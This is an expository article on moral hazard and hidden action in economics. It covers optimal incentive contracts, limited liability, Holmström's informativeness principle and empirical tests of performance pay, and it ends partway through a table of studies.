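# Moral hazard and hidden action: the informativeness principle and optimal incentive contracts

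## Hidden action and the cost of giving incentives

Moral hazard arises when one party delegates a task to another, cannot watch the work, and has to judge it by results that also depend on luck. The party who delegates is called the principal, the party who does the work is the agent, and the agent's unseen choice is a hidden action. The term moral hazard comes from insurance. A household insured against burglary decides each night whether to lock the windows, and the insurer never sees what it does. Claims don't reveal the choice for certain, because careful households are sometimes robbed and careless ones sometimes are not. If the policy covers the whole loss, the household has little to gain from locking up. Without cover it locks up, but it also bears a risk that the insurer could bear more cheaply.

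The same problem arises whenever one person works unobserved for another. *Moral Hazard* (Rasmusen, 2005), a textbook chapter, lists the plantation owner and the sharecropper, the landlord and the tenant who may neglect the building, and the bondholders of a company whose stockholders choose how risky its projects are. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016), its background paper for that year's economics prize, traces the concern back to Adam Smith, who thought sharecropping gave tenants too little reason to improve the land.

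Hidden action differs from adverse selection in what the two sides know when they sign the contract. An employer who knows a worker's ability but cannot see the worker's effort faces moral hazard. If the worker knows their own ability before signing and the employer does not, the problem is adverse selection, which has its own theory.

### The model and its two constraints

Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, sets out the standard model. The principal offers a contract and the agent accepts or refuses it. An agent who accepts chooses an effort e, at a private cost c(e). Effort and luck together produce a result x, which both sides can see, and the contract pays the agent s(x). "Effort" is only a label: it covers any choice that helps the principal and costs the agent something. The agent's utility is u(s(x)) − c(e), where u measures how much the agent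 values money, and the principal keeps x − s(x). Writing E[· | e] for the average over luck when effort is e, the principal looks for the effort and the payment rule that maximise

E[x − s(x) | e]

subject to

E[u(s(x)) | e] − c(e) ≥ U

E[u(s(x)) | e] − c(e) ≥ E[u(s(x)) | e′] − c(e′), whatever other effort e′ the agent might choose.

The first inequality, the participation constraint, requires the job to give the agent at least U, the expected utility available elsewhere. The second is the incentive constraint. The principal cannot observe effort, so the pay must make the agent prefer the effort the principal wants. If the principal could observe effort, this constraint would not be needed, and the best outcome would be what economists call the first-best. The best outcome with the constraint is the second-best.

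This model simplifies by assuming that both sides hold the same beliefs about the odds, that a court can verify the result and enforce the contract, and that the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Rasmusen treats the last assumption as a modelling convenience, because U can stand for whatever rival employers would pay.

Economists usually assume that the agent is risk averse, preferring a certain payment to an uncertain one with the same average, while the principal, who is often richer or better diversified, cares only about the average. The best way to share risk is then for the principal to bear all of it by paying a fixed wage, which protects the agent from bad luck. But because effort is burdensome and doesn't raise a fixed wage, the agent will make as little effort as possible.

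A small example, with numbers chosen to come out evenly, shows the size of the problem. Laffont and Martimort (2001) work through the general case of two effort levels and two outcomes in *The Theory of Incentives I*. In this example, a project succeeds with probability 0.8 if the agent works and 0.4 if not. The agent's utility is the square root of the wage, minus 1 if the agent works, and the agent can get utility 2 elsewhere.

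When effort is observable, the contract can pay a fixed wage of 9 on condition that the agent works. This gives the agent utility √9 − 1 = 2, which is enough for the agent to accept. When effort is hidden, that condition cannot be enforced. The agent would get utility 2 by working and √9 = 3 by idling, so the agent idles.

The agent will work only if pay depends on success. Effort raises the chance of success by 0.4, so it raises the agent's expected utility from pay by 0.4 times the gap between utility after success and utility after failure. That gain must cover the effort cost of 1, so the gap must be at least 2.5. For the agent to accept the contract, expected utility from pay must be 3, which leaves 2 after the cost of effort. With a gap of 2.5, this requires utility of 3.5 after success and 1 after failure. Squaring these utilities gives wages of 12.25 and 1.

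| Wage after success / after failure | Agent's expected utility if working | If not working | Average wage the principal pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 / 9 | 2 | 3 | 9, for no effort |
| 12.25 / 1 | 2 | 2 | 10, for effort |
| 4 / 4 | 1 | 2 | 4, for no effort |

(Where the agent is indifferent, as in the middle row, theorists assume that the agent does what the principal prefers; a slightly larger bonus would settle it.)

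The average wage is 0.8 × 12.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 10, which is 1 more than under observable effort. The extra 1 only compensates the agent for the risk, so the agent's expected utility is still 2. As Holmström points out, the principal ultimately pays for the agent's extra risk and effort, because the contract must satisfy the participation constraint.

With square-root utility, the average wage equals the square of the agent's average utility from pay plus the variance of that utility, so the cost of risk is the variance, 0.8 × 0.2 × 2.5² = 1. If an idle agent succeeded with probability 0.5 instead of 0.4, success would be weaker evidence of work. The gap in utility between success and failure would then have to widen from 2.5 to 3.33, raising the cost of risk from 1 to about 1.78. In a closely related example, Laffont and Martimort find that the cost rises with the agent's risk aversion, the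 cost of effort and the noise in the result.

Once the agent has worked, but before the result is known, the risk in the contract is no longer needed as an incentive. Both sides would then gain by replacing the contract with a fixed wage of 9.5, which the agent would prefer to the gamble and which would cost the principal less than 10. But an agent who expected this would not have worked, so the principal must commit not to renegotiate, as Stole (1993) stresses in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*.

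### Grossman and Hart's two steps

In the example so far, the principal is assumed to want effort. Whether effort is worth the cost of inducing it is a separate question, so Grossman and Hart (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, solve the problem in two steps. For each action the agent might choose, the principal first finds the cheapest contract that would lead the agent to choose it. The principal then compares what each action brings in with what its contract costs, and picks the action with the largest difference.

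In the example, step one gives a cost of 10 for effort and 4 for no effort, since a wage of 4 gives the agent √4 = 2, which matches the outside option. For step two, let S be how much more success is worth to the principal than failure. Effort adds 0.4 × S on average. When effort is observable, it costs 9 − 4 = 5 more than no effort, so it is worth having if S exceeds 12.5. When effort is hidden, it costs 10 − 4 = 6 more, so the principal asks for it only if S exceeds 15.

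When S is between 12.5 and 15, the principal pays a flat wage of 4 and gets no effort, although effort would be worth its cost if the principal could observe it. At S = 14, observable effort would add 5.6 in value and raise wages by only 5, so hidden action causes a loss of 0.6. When S is above 15, the agent works as in the first-best, and the loss is the extra 1 in expected wages that compensates the agent for risk. A researcher who studied only firms with bonus schemes would miss the projects on which the principal had given up on incentives.

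Step one is harder than it looks in the two-outcome case because the utility function is curved. In terms of wages, the incentive constraint in the example is √(wage after success) − √(wage after failure) ≥ 2.5. A contract paying 12.25 after success and 1 after failure satisfies it, as does one paying 6.25 and 0. Their average, 9.25 and 0.5, does not, because the gap in square roots is only about 2.33. The set of contracts satisfying the constraint is therefore not convex, and such a set can have false optima, where no small change helps but a large one would.

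Grossman and Hart's remedy is to let the principal choose the agent's utility for each result, then work out the wage that provides it. In utility units the two contracts are (3.5, 1) and (2.5, 0), their average is (3, 0.5), and the gap is still 2.5. Both constraints are now linear. The expected wage, 0.8 times the square of the first utility plus 0.2 times the square of the second, is convex because each further unit of utility requires a larger wage increase when the agent is risk-averse. The problem is therefore a convex program, so any local minimum is also global and standard methods can find it.

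The trick requires that the agent's attitude to gambles over income not depend on the action taken. This holds when utility is separable into a term for money and a term for effort, as in the example. Separability also explains why the contract gives the agent exactly as much utility as the outside option. If it gave more, the principal could save money by lowering the agent's utility by the same amount after every result, which would leave the differences in utility between results unchanged. Without separability, this argument can fail because a richer agent may be cheaper to motivate.

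Grossman and Hart prove that an optimal contract exists when the number of possible results is finite. They also show that no contract can make an agent choose a costly action when a less costly one produces the same results with the same odds. If the agent is risk-averse and the first-best action is not the least costly one, the principal earns strictly less than in the first-best.

They prove much less about the shape of pay. Better results need not bring higher wages. With more than two possible actions and no further assumptions, Stole reports, the only general conclusion is that pay cannot fall everywhere as results improve, which he calls "a very weak result". Even with only two actions, pay can fall over part of the range once there are three outcomes. In Stole's example, effort produces the low, middle and high results with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and idleness produces them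 with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The middle result is four times as likely from an idle agent as from a hard-working one, so the principal should pay least for it. For the square-root agent used above, the cheapest contract that secures effort pays about 7.8 after the low result, 0.35 after the middle one and 13.3 after the high one.

Grossman and Hart can prove that wages rise with results only by adding conditions on how effort changes the probability of each result. They had another reason to return to the full incentive constraint, because the economist James Mirrlees had shown that the first-order approach, used in most earlier work, is generally invalid. That approach checks only that small changes in effort bring the agent no gain. Edmans and Gabaix cite Grossman and Hart's paper for the point that optimal contracts can be highly complex even in simple settings.

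Grossman and Hart also assume that low enough pay can make the agent as badly off as the incentives require. Square-root utility violates this assumption because it cannot fall below zero. If an idle agent had succeeded with probability 0.6, the utility gap would have had to be 5 and utility after failure would have had to be −1, which no wage can produce.

### Limited liability

Holmström lists three cases in which hidden action costs the principal nothing. In the first, luck plays no part, so the principal can infer the agent's effort from the result. In the second, luck matters, but some bad results are impossible if the agent works, so the contract can punish those results severely without ever punishing an agent who works. In the third, the agent is risk neutral and cares only about average pay.

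Suppose such an agent has an effort cost of 1, an outside option worth nothing, and the same probabilities as before. Because the agent's utility equals money, pay must be 2.5 higher after success than after failure. The agent could receive 1.5 after success and pay the principal 1 after failure. An agent who works then gets 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 1 on average, which exactly covers the cost of effort. The principal therefore pays 1 on average, the same as if effort were observable.

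This amounts to selling the project to the agent. If success is worth 2.5 and failure nothing, the contract is exactly a sale at a price of 1. The agent keeps whatever the project yields and ends up with 1.5 after success and −1 after failure. Laffont and Martimort show that selling a more valuable project outright also achieves the first-best, at a price equal to the expected profit from working. The agent then receives the whole return on effort and so has an incentive to weigh it properly. The principal takes the gain in advance through the price.

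This works only if the agent can lose money. Bankruptcy law, statutes that protect shareholders and poverty all limit what an agent can be made to pay, a constraint economists call limited liability. If pay cannot fall below zero, failure pays 0, and the gap of 2.5 must come entirely from a reward for success. The average wage is then 0.8 × 2.5 = 2. Effort costs the agent 1, and the other 1 is an agency rent, which is pay above what it would take to fill the job. The principal has to concede this rent because effort is hidden and punishment is limited. The rent is smaller if the agent has some wealth to lose. It falls to 0.5 if failure can cost the agent 0.5, and to zero if failure can cost 1.

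The agent here is indifferent to risk, so the principal's loss comes from the floor on pay. The 1 that the principal spent on risk in the earlier example benefited nobody, but the rent of 1 goes to the agent. Value is wasted only when the principal forgoes effort to avoid paying the rent. Effort is worth its cost of 1 if 0.4 × S exceeds 1, so the value of success, S, must be more than 2.5. But the principal must pay 2 on average to get effort and can have an idle agent for nothing, and therefore asks for effort only if S exceeds 5. At S = 4, effort would add 1.6 in value at a cost of 1, but the principal turns it down.

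Balmaceda, Balseiro and Correa, in *The cost of moral hazard and limited liability in the principal-agent problem*, compare total welfare when the agent makes the efficient effort with total welfare under the contract the principal chooses. They prove that, if better results are always stronger evidence of higher effort, the worst possible ratio of the first to the second equals the number of effort levels available. With two levels, efficient welfare can therefore be up to twice actual welfare. In the example, when S is just under 5, efficient effort would yield 3 in total and the principal's contract yields 2, a ratio of 1.5.

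Sappington (1983), in *Limited liability contracts between principal and agent*, gave an early and influential analysis of the floor. His agent is also risk neutral but, unlike the one above, learns after signing and before choosing effort how favourable conditions are. Without a floor, the principal can again sell the project to the agent and get efficient output in all conditions. Sappington proved that when the floor binds, the principal asks for less than the efficient output except in the most favourable conditions and perhaps in some very poor ones.

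His numerical example shows why. Conditions are good or bad with equal chance, and the efficient outputs are 2 and 0.5 respectively. An agent in good conditions can pretend they are bad and easily produce the smaller amount, so the principal must pay a premium for the truth. If the principal demands the efficient 0.5 in bad conditions, the premium is 3/16. Cutting the demand to 2/7 makes the pretence less attractive and lowers the premium to 3/49, so the principal gives up some output in bad conditions to pay less in good ones. If the agent can bear large enough losses, the principal has no reason to make this cut and can achieve the first-best outcome. Sappington notes that the model can also be read as describing an agent who is risk neutral above the floor and infinitely averse to falling below it. The distinction between a floor and risk aversion is therefore partly a matter of interpretation,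 though in the ordinary reading the agent simply cannot pay.

Robert Innes (1990) asked what form the contract takes when the agent is a manager, the principal is a group of investors, and output can vary over a range. In *When Is (Performance-Sensitive) Debt Optimal?*, Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2026) summarise his result as showing that debt is optimal if limited liability protects the manager and the investors' payoff never falls as output rises. Under a debt contract with a repayment of 10, if output is 7, investors take all of it and the manager gets nothing. If output is 15, investors take 10 and the manager keeps 5.

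Investors cannot punish a manager for low output beyond paying nothing, so they motivate the manager by paying as much as they can for high output. Pay can rise by at most one dollar for each extra dollar of output. If it rose faster, the manager could secretly put private money into the firm, report higher output and collect more than went in. The resulting contract pays nothing up to a threshold and then rises dollar for dollar, which is exactly what the owner of an indebted firm receives. In this sense, debt is as close as a manager without wealth can come to buying the project, because the manager pays for it later and only as far as the proceeds allow.

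Innes's result requires both sides to be risk neutral, since debt would expose a risk-averse manager to every swing in output above the repayment. Even with risk neutrality and a floor on pay, debt is not always the best contract. *The form of incentive contracts* (2012) finds that, under these two conditions, the optimal contract is debt where the return to motivating the agent rises as circumstances improve, and a capped bonus where that return falls.

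## Which signals a contract should use

The contracts described so far depend only on the result. Employers usually have other information too, such as a supervisor's report, a record of hours or news that a storm closed the roads. Whether an observation belongs in the contract depends on how pay should respond to evidence in general.

### Pay and the likelihood ratio

Earlier economists wrote the result as a function of effort and a random state of the world, then averaged over the states. Mirrlees dropped the state and treated the result x itself as a random variable whose distribution depends on the agent's action. Choosing how hard to work then means choosing a probability distribution. Write a for the action (e in the model above), f for the probability of result x under that action, and f_a for the rate at which this probability rises as the agent works harder. If x varies continuously,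 f is a probability density. With this formulation Holmström, in *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), characterises the best payment rule s(x) by

G′(x − s(x)) / u′(s(x)) = λ + μ · f_a(x, a) / f(x, a)

Here G′ is the utility the principal gets from one more unit of money, and u′ is the utility the agent gets from it. If the principal is risk neutral, G′ equals 1 and the left side is 1/u′, which rises with pay because the agent is risk averse. On the right, λ and μ measure how much the principal would gain if the participation constraint and the incentive constraint, respectively, were slightly looser.

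The last term, f_a/f, is the likelihood ratio. It is positive for results that harder work makes more likely, negative for those it makes less likely, and zero on average. If μ were zero, pay would share risk optimally, which means a fixed wage when the principal is risk neutral. Holmström proves that μ is positive, so for a given λ, pay is above the risk-sharing level when the ratio is positive and below it when the ratio is negative.

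With only two effort levels, the ratio becomes 1 minus the probability of the result under low effort divided by its probability under high effort. In the earlier example, this is 1 − 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for success and 1 − 0.6/0.2 = −2 for failure. Setting λ = 6 and μ = 2 makes the right side 7 after success and 2 after failure. For square-root utility, 1/u′ is twice the square root of the wage, so the square roots are 3.5 and 1, and the wages are 12.25 and 1, as before.

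The principal doesn't need to estimate effort, because anyone who knows the contract and the agent's preferences can work out which action the agent will take. The contract still uses the ratio a statistician would compute to estimate effort from x, f_a/f, because it compares the incentive a payment creates with what the payment costs. An extra dollar after result x costs the principal in proportion to how often x occurs, which is f, and strengthens the incentive in proportion to how much more often x occurs when the agent works harder, which is f_a. Incentives are therefore cheapest where f_a is large relative to f. Holmström concedes that the reading of pay as inference is "not quite accurate", but thinks it matches how people reason in practice.

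It also explains why pay can fall as results improve, as in Stole's three-outcome example, and why insurance policies carry deductibles. Suppose the household insured against burglary can lock its windows, which affects whether a burglar gets in but not how much the burglar takes. Every size of loss is then equally strong evidence about whether the household locked them. Holmström shows that the household should pay the same deductible after any burglary and a risk-neutral insurer should cover the rest.

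### Mirrlees's two warnings

Holmström's formula relies on the first-order approach, which checks only whether the manager would gain from small changes in effort. Mirrlees showed that this approach can fail in *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour*, circulated in 1975 and published in 1999. *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard* (Azevedo and Wolff, 2025) gives an example in which a manager has $50,000 of savings and logarithmic utility, and output varies around the manager's effort with a standard deviation of $20,000. When the manager's outside option is worth nothing, the best contract pays nothing until output reaches $113,100 and induces effort that yields $177,200 on average. Under this contract, the manager would be just as well off making no effort. The first-order approach overlooks that option and therefore gives the wrong contract.

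Rogerson (1985), in *The First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, identified two conditions that together make the first-order approach valid. Better results must be stronger evidence of effort, and the probability of falling below any result must decline with effort at a diminishing rate. Pay then never falls as results improve, and each unit of effort adds less to the agent's expected utility from pay than the one before, so an action that no small change can improve is the agent's best.

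The condition on diminishing returns is severe. If the result is effort plus random noise, the condition requires larger positive errors always to be more likely than smaller ones, which no bell curve satisfies. Jewitt (1988), in *Justifying the First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, rejected it as too restrictive. He also showed that Rogerson's conditions do not work when the principal observes more than one measure, which is the case that matters when choosing signals, and he supplied other conditions that cover it. Azevedo and Wolff prove that with a floor on pay and some further conditions, mainly that better results are stronger evidence of effort, the first-order approach is valid once the agent's outside option is good enough. In their example, an outside option worth more than $600 is sufficient.

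Mirrlees also warned about punishment. Suppose that results are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, that their mean is 1 if the agent works and 0 if not, and that working lowers the agent's utility by 1 unit. The contract pays a fixed wage unless the result falls below some cut-off, when the agent suffers a penalty just large enough to deter idling.

| Cut-off | Chance of the penalty if working | Chance if idle | Penalty needed, in utility | Average loss to an agent who works |
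|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 44 | 47 | 0.063 |
| −3 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 740 | 759 | 0.024 |
| −4 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 32,000 | 31,900 | 0.009 |

As the cut-off moves down, the penalty grows enormously, but an agent who works is so unlikely to suffer it that the average loss shrinks towards zero. The extra wage that compensates for the risk shrinks too, so the principal can get arbitrarily close to the first-best but never reach it. No optimal contract exists, because a lower cut-off with a harsher penalty is always better. Holmström's explanation is that, under a normal distribution, a sufficiently bad result is overwhelming evidence of low effort.

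He also calls the example extremely unrealistic. It works only if the principal can make the agent's utility as low as the scheme requires, so any bound on punishment rules it out. Azevedo and Wolff impose such a bound and find that, for logarithmic utility and normally distributed results, the best contract typically pays nothing up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line. The line is straight because both sides of Holmström's formula are linear. With logarithmic utility, 1/u′ is the agent's wealth including pay, and with normally distributed results, the likelihood ratio rises linearly with x.

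### The informativeness principle

Now let both sides observe a further signal y at no cost. Holmström calls the signal valuable if a contract that uses it can make both parties strictly better off than the best contract based on x alone. He proves that a signal is valuable if and only if it is informative. An uninformative signal is one for which the joint probability of x and y splits into two factors,

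f(x, y, a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a),

so that the action affects only the factor without y. In that case x is a sufficient statistic for the pair: it already contains everything that x and y together reveal about the action. The theorem assumes that the contract based on x leads the agent to a single best action, which is neither the lowest nor the highest available. As Holmström acknowledges, Steven Shavell independently proved that informative signals have value, and economists credit the principle to both men's papers of 1979.

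An uninformative signal y is worthless because the principal can replace any contract that pays according to both x and y with one that pays according to x alone. For each x, the new contract makes a single payment that gives the agent the same average utility as the old payments did. Given x, the odds of each value of y don't depend on what the agent did, so the agent's expected utility from every action is unchanged and the agent acts as before. Because the agent is risk averse, the new contract costs the principal no more on average, and less if pay had varied with y for a given x.

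If the signal y is informative, harder work makes some values of y relatively more likely after a given result. The principal can take the best contract that ignores y and add a small bet, paying slightly more for those values and slightly less for the others, so that average pay is unchanged if the agent takes the intended action. Halving the bet halves the incentive it adds but cuts the cost of its risk to about a quarter. Since μ is positive, the extra incentive is valuable to the principal, so a small enough bet is worth more than its risk costs, and the principal can pass part of the gain to the agent.

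This argument holds even when the signal is noisy, because noise only reduces how much pay should depend on the signal. If y is independent of the result, it is informative if it depends on effort at all, so Holmström concludes that both parties can benefit from even the most casual supervision. The principal can also investigate only after bad results, or at random, which costs less and still yields an informative signal.

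### The repairman

Holmström illustrates the theory with a repairman whose work determines how long a machine runs before it breaks down. The running time x, which equals its value in money, follows an exponential distribution with mean a. The repairman's utility is 2√s − a², and the principal is risk neutral. Holmström sets λ to 1/2 and measures welfare as the principal's profit plus half the repairman's utility.

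If the principal could observe effort, the best contract would pay 1/4 for a = 1. The repairman's utility would be 0, so profit and welfare would both be 3/4. When effort is hidden, the likelihood ratio is (x − a)/a², the best effort to ask for falls to 1/2, and pay becomes (1/4 + x/2)². The repairman gets 1/16 if the machine breaks down at once and 25/16 if it runs for 2. Average pay is 5/16, which leaves the principal 3/16. The repairman's utility is 3/4 and counts at half weight, so welfare is 3/16 + 3/8 = 9/16.

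We can find what a signal is worth here by holding effort at 1/2 and the repairman's utility at 3/4. The average pay needed is then 1/4 + a²/I, where I is the Fisher information, a statistical measure of how much the observations reveal about an unknown quantity, and equals the variance of the likelihood ratio. The more the observations reveal, the less pay has to vary to give the same incentive. In the original example I is 4, so the average pay is 5/16, as above.

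Suppose the machine also has a second part, which the repairman cannot influence and which fails after an average time of k = 1/2. The machine stops when either part fails. If nobody can tell which part failed, I drops to 1 and average pay rises to 1/2. If the contract can depend on which part failed, I is 2 and average pay is 3/8, a saving of 1/8. For comparison, the last row of the table replaces this signal with an inspection of the work, which the repairman passes with probability 1/4 + a/2.

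| What the contract can use | Pay | I | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time only | 4x² | 1 | 1/2 |
| Running time and which part failed | x² if the repairman's part, (1/2 + x)² if the other | 2 | 3/8 |
| Running time and the inspection | x² after a fail, (1/2 + x)² after a pass | 2 | 3/8 |

(The two-part machine runs for only 1/4 on average, so a principal who earned nothing else from it would settle for less effort. The comparison concerns only the cost of a given effort, Grossman and Hart's first step.)

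The inspection is evidence about the repairman's effort, while which part failed shows whether bad luck ended the run. The two signals save the same amount and lead to the same pay rule. Holmström points out that the theory does not need to distinguish them, since information about luck also changes what can be inferred about effort from the result. If a natural disaster destroys a sharecropper's harvest, the size of the harvest is no longer evidence about the work, and pay should go back to plain risk sharing.

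Under the controllability principle, an old accounting rule, pay should depend only on what the agent controls. Read literally, the rule would forbid paying the repairman more when the other part fails. Holmström reinterprets it as a rule to use the most informative measure available, even if that measure involves events outside the agent's control.

### Limits of the principle

The theorem does not measure how much a signal is worth, so it cannot be used to decide whether to pay for one. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014), in *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting*, observe that the benefits of a more precise signal are hard to quantify and therefore to compare with its cost. In Mirrlees's example with normally distributed output, even observing the agent's action perfectly would be worth almost nothing, because rarely imposed penalties already come close to the first-best.

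Holmström suspected that a signal is worth more the more it makes the likelihood ratio vary. In 1995, Son Ku Kim proposed ranking sets of signals by how widely they spread this ratio around its average (recounted in Demougin and Fluet, 1998, *Mechanism Sufficient Statistic in the Risk-Neutral Agency Problem*). Xie (2015), in *Information, Risk Sharing and Incentives in Agency Problems*, proves that, where the first-order approach is valid, one set of signals is at least as good as another for every risk-neutral principal exactly when it spreads the ratio more widely in Kim's sense. This ranking can compare a time sheet with a customer survey, whereas Holmström's principle applies only when one set of signals contains the other (*Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, 2025).

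Xie also finds a case where the informativeness principle fails. If the principal is risk averse and the contract cannot depend on the outcome itself, a measure of the outcome can help the two sides share risk even when it carries no information about effort.

Holmström warned that an informative signal can be useless if the form of the contract is restricted. Suppose careful work keeps a furnace close to its target temperature without changing the average. If pay can only rise or fall in proportion to temperature, the contract can reward a hotter or colder furnace but not a steadier one. A bonus for keeping the temperature within a set range would reward the careful worker.

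A different difficulty arises when the first-order approach fails. In *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2019) describe a manager who can run a sound project, shirk, or put the firm's money into a hopeless project of personal interest. Hours in the office are evidence about shirking, but they have no value if the manager's real temptation is the hopeless project, which also requires time at a desk.

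Even a signal that passes the stricter test of helping to distinguish the intended action from every alternative may have no value in a contract. In an example from Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb's *The Generalized Informativeness Principle* (2014), the agent can idle in two ways. If the agent works, success with signal 0 and success with signal 1 each have probability 1/4. One way of idling halves the probability of success with signal 1, and the other halves the probability of success with signal 0. Paying a premium for signal 1 deters the first kind of idling but makes the second more attractive by the same amount, so the best contract ignores the signal. This result depends on an exact tie, which almost any small change in the numbers would break. The paper proves that, wherever giving incentives is costly, a signal that passes the stricter test has value except in such coincidences,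 so the informativeness principle holds in a slightly weaker form.

Limited liability is a more serious problem for the informativeness principle, because it removes the value of informative signals without any coincidence. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014), in *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability*, give an example with a risk-neutral agent whose effort costs 1. High output has probability 2/3 with effort and 1/4 without it, and a second signal adds no information when output is high. When output is low, one value of the signal is three times as likely without effort as with it, and the other is only one and a half times as likely. The principal would like to pay less after the first value than after the second, but pay after low output is already zero. The best contract therefore pays 2.4 after high output and nothing after low output, whatever the signal. They find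 the same in an example with a risk-averse agent, so the result comes from the floor on pay.

Chaigneau and colleagues derive an exact test for whether a signal is useful in the debt contracts of the previous section. The signal must add evidence about effort once investors know that output has exceeded the repayment. A contract can use such a signal only to change the size of the repayment. Debt already holds the manager's pay at its lower or upper limit, so a signal can be informative at almost every level of output and still go unused.

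Demougin and Fluet show that when both parties are risk-neutral and the law limits penalties, the principal can, under their conditions, reduce all the available information to a pass or a fail without loss. If an inspector runs several independent checks on the agent's work, the best contract pays a bonus only when the agent passes every check, and treats one failure the same as several.

All these results take as given how the agent's action affects the signals. *Endogenous Correlation and Moral Hazard* (Fleckinger and Kirkegaard, 2017) studies an agent who can also manipulate how closely the performance measure moves with an outside signal such as the business cycle. A higher correlation helps the principal filter out luck when the agent cannot change it, but when the agent can, the contract must also provide incentives for that choice.

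The principle changes if the agent can fine-tune the joint distribution of all the measures, including those outside the contract. The best pay rule then looks as if the principal were drawing inferences about the outcome the principal values rather than about the agent's action. A measure helps only if it improves those inferences, so if the contract can depend directly on the valued outcome, other measures add nothing. Intuitively, if the contract paid more for a favourable signal at the same outcome, the agent would put effort into producing the signal. On this view, owners should write contracts only on outcomes they value, which fits executive contracts that tie pay to a handful of measures. The assumption is demanding, though. A chief executive who influences both strategy and accounts comes closer to meeting it than the repairman, who cannot choose which part fails.

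## Tests on contracts between people

Economists have tested three predictions of this theory on real contracts: that people produce more when their pay depends on results, that incentives are weaker where results are noisier, and that pay does not depend on luck that both sides can observe.

### Piece rates and effort

Between 1994 and 1995 Safelite, an American company that installs car windshields, switched its installers from hourly pay to piece rates. Lazear (2000), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, found that output per worker rose by 44%. Profits also rose, which Lazear takes as a sign that the old pay system had been a poor choice.

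A piece rate also changes who wants the job. A fast installer earns more under it than under an hourly wage, and a slow one may do better elsewhere. *Safelight Autoglass*, a set of MIT Sloan teaching slides, rounds the productivity gain to 40% and attributes half to the same workers producing more and half to the firm attracting better ones. The model describes only the first effect, because it has a single agent whose ability is fixed. In an earlier working paper, Lazear put the gain at about 20% to 36%, depending on what the analysis held constant, and found that about half of the worker-specific part went to the workers as higher wages. The participation constraint is one reason wages might rise, since harder work at the old wage would have made the job less attractive.

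Safelite chose to switch, however, and firms that do so may differ from others in ways that also affect output. Shearer (2004), in *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages and Incentives*, avoided this problem with an experiment in a tree-planting firm in British Columbia that normally paid by the tree. He picked nine of its planters at random, all men, and randomly assigned them to piece rates or a fixed daily wage on three blocks of land. Each planter spent equal numbers of days under the two systems on each block where he worked. The planters did not know about the experiment. The firm told them that it had not agreed a price per tree for some of the land.

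Over 120 days of planting, the men averaged 1,256 trees a day on piece rates and 1,037 on fixed wages. After allowing for differences between planters and blocks, Shearer puts the gain at about 20%, close to the half of Safelite's gain that came from the same workers producing more. Every man planted more on piece rates, by between 15 and 407 trees a day. The gain ranged from 8% on one block to 31% on another. Shearer thinks this was mainly because the firm had misjudged the ground and set the piece rate too high or too low.

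The men on fixed wages still planted more than four-fifths as many trees as under piece rates, whereas in the basic model an agent on a fixed wage does as little as possible. Shearer attributes this to the risk that a planter caught shirking would lose later piece-rate work. A permanent switch to fixed wages would remove that risk, so the experiment does not directly measure the effect of such a switch. It also overstates the saving from piece rates. The cost per tree was 13% lower under piece rates, but Shearer estimates that a permanent fixed wage of about $200 a day, instead of the $217 the men received, would have produced the same effort. Fixed wages would then have cost only 2.7% more per tree. The experiment also could not measure any change in who applies for the job, because all nine men already worked for a firm that paid by the tree.

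Planting trees and fitting windshields are simple tasks whose results an employer can count. The evidence that financial incentives improve performance is much weaker across a wider range of tasks. In *Financial Incentives and Performance*, Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 1,568 estimates from 44 experimental studies in economics, covering school grades, blood donation, games and paid work. Less precise estimates tended to show larger effects, which happens when researchers and journals favour positive findings. After correcting for this, they found an average effect close to zero in field experiments and a small positive effect in laboratory experiments (a partial correlation of 0.07). They conclude that the evidence is inconsistent with standard economic models.

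People enjoy some of these tasks or do them out of kindness, and psychologists have long argued that payment can weaken such motives. But Cala and colleagues found only small differences between kinds of task, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Their estimates are also partial correlations, which measure the effect of pay relative to other variation in performance. In a simple comparison of means, Shearer's 219 extra trees a day correspond to a correlation of about 0.39. If daily output had varied twice as much, the same gain would have given a correlation of about 0.21. A small correlation can therefore correspond to a gain that an employer would care about, although a true correlation of zero would still mean no gain.

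The design of the scheme matters too. In *Making the right call*, Clemens and Sauermann (2025) studied a generous bonus tied to performance thresholds. It had no effect on average performance, but it did have an effect among high-skilled workers. They suggest that effort costs differ with skill, which fits the incentive constraint, since a worker has no reason to try for a threshold that takes more effort than the bonus is worth. Employers may also prefer other schemes even where workers respond strongly to piece rates. Helper, Kleiner and Wang observe that piece rates have been declining in manufacturing for decades.

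### Noise and the strength of incentives

The second prediction comes from the trade-off between insurance and incentives. Most tests rely on a model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in which the agent receives a fixed sum plus a share of output. The best share is

1 / (1 + r · c″ · σ²)

where r is the agent's risk aversion, c″ is the rate at which the marginal cost of effort rises, and σ² is the variance of the noise in output. If r · c″ equals 1, the share is 1/2 when the variance is 1 and 1/5 when it is 4. Noise makes incentives more expensive, so the principal asks for less effort. Grossman and Hart's general model yields no such formula, and a failure of the prediction would therefore count against this special case before it counted against the wider theory.

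Aggarwal and Samwick (1998), in *The Other Side of the Tradeoff*, found strong support for the predicted tradeoff between risk and incentives among executives of large American corporations. Executives' pay was about ten times more sensitive to firm performance at the firms with the least volatile share prices than at those with the most volatile. They argue that earlier studies, by ignoring volatility, underestimated how strongly pay depends on performance.

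Other researchers did not find the same pattern. In *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, Prendergast (2002) sorted the existing studies by whether incentives weakened or strengthened as risk increased.

| Setting | Weaker with risk | No clear relation | Stronger with risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | 3 | 5 | 3 |
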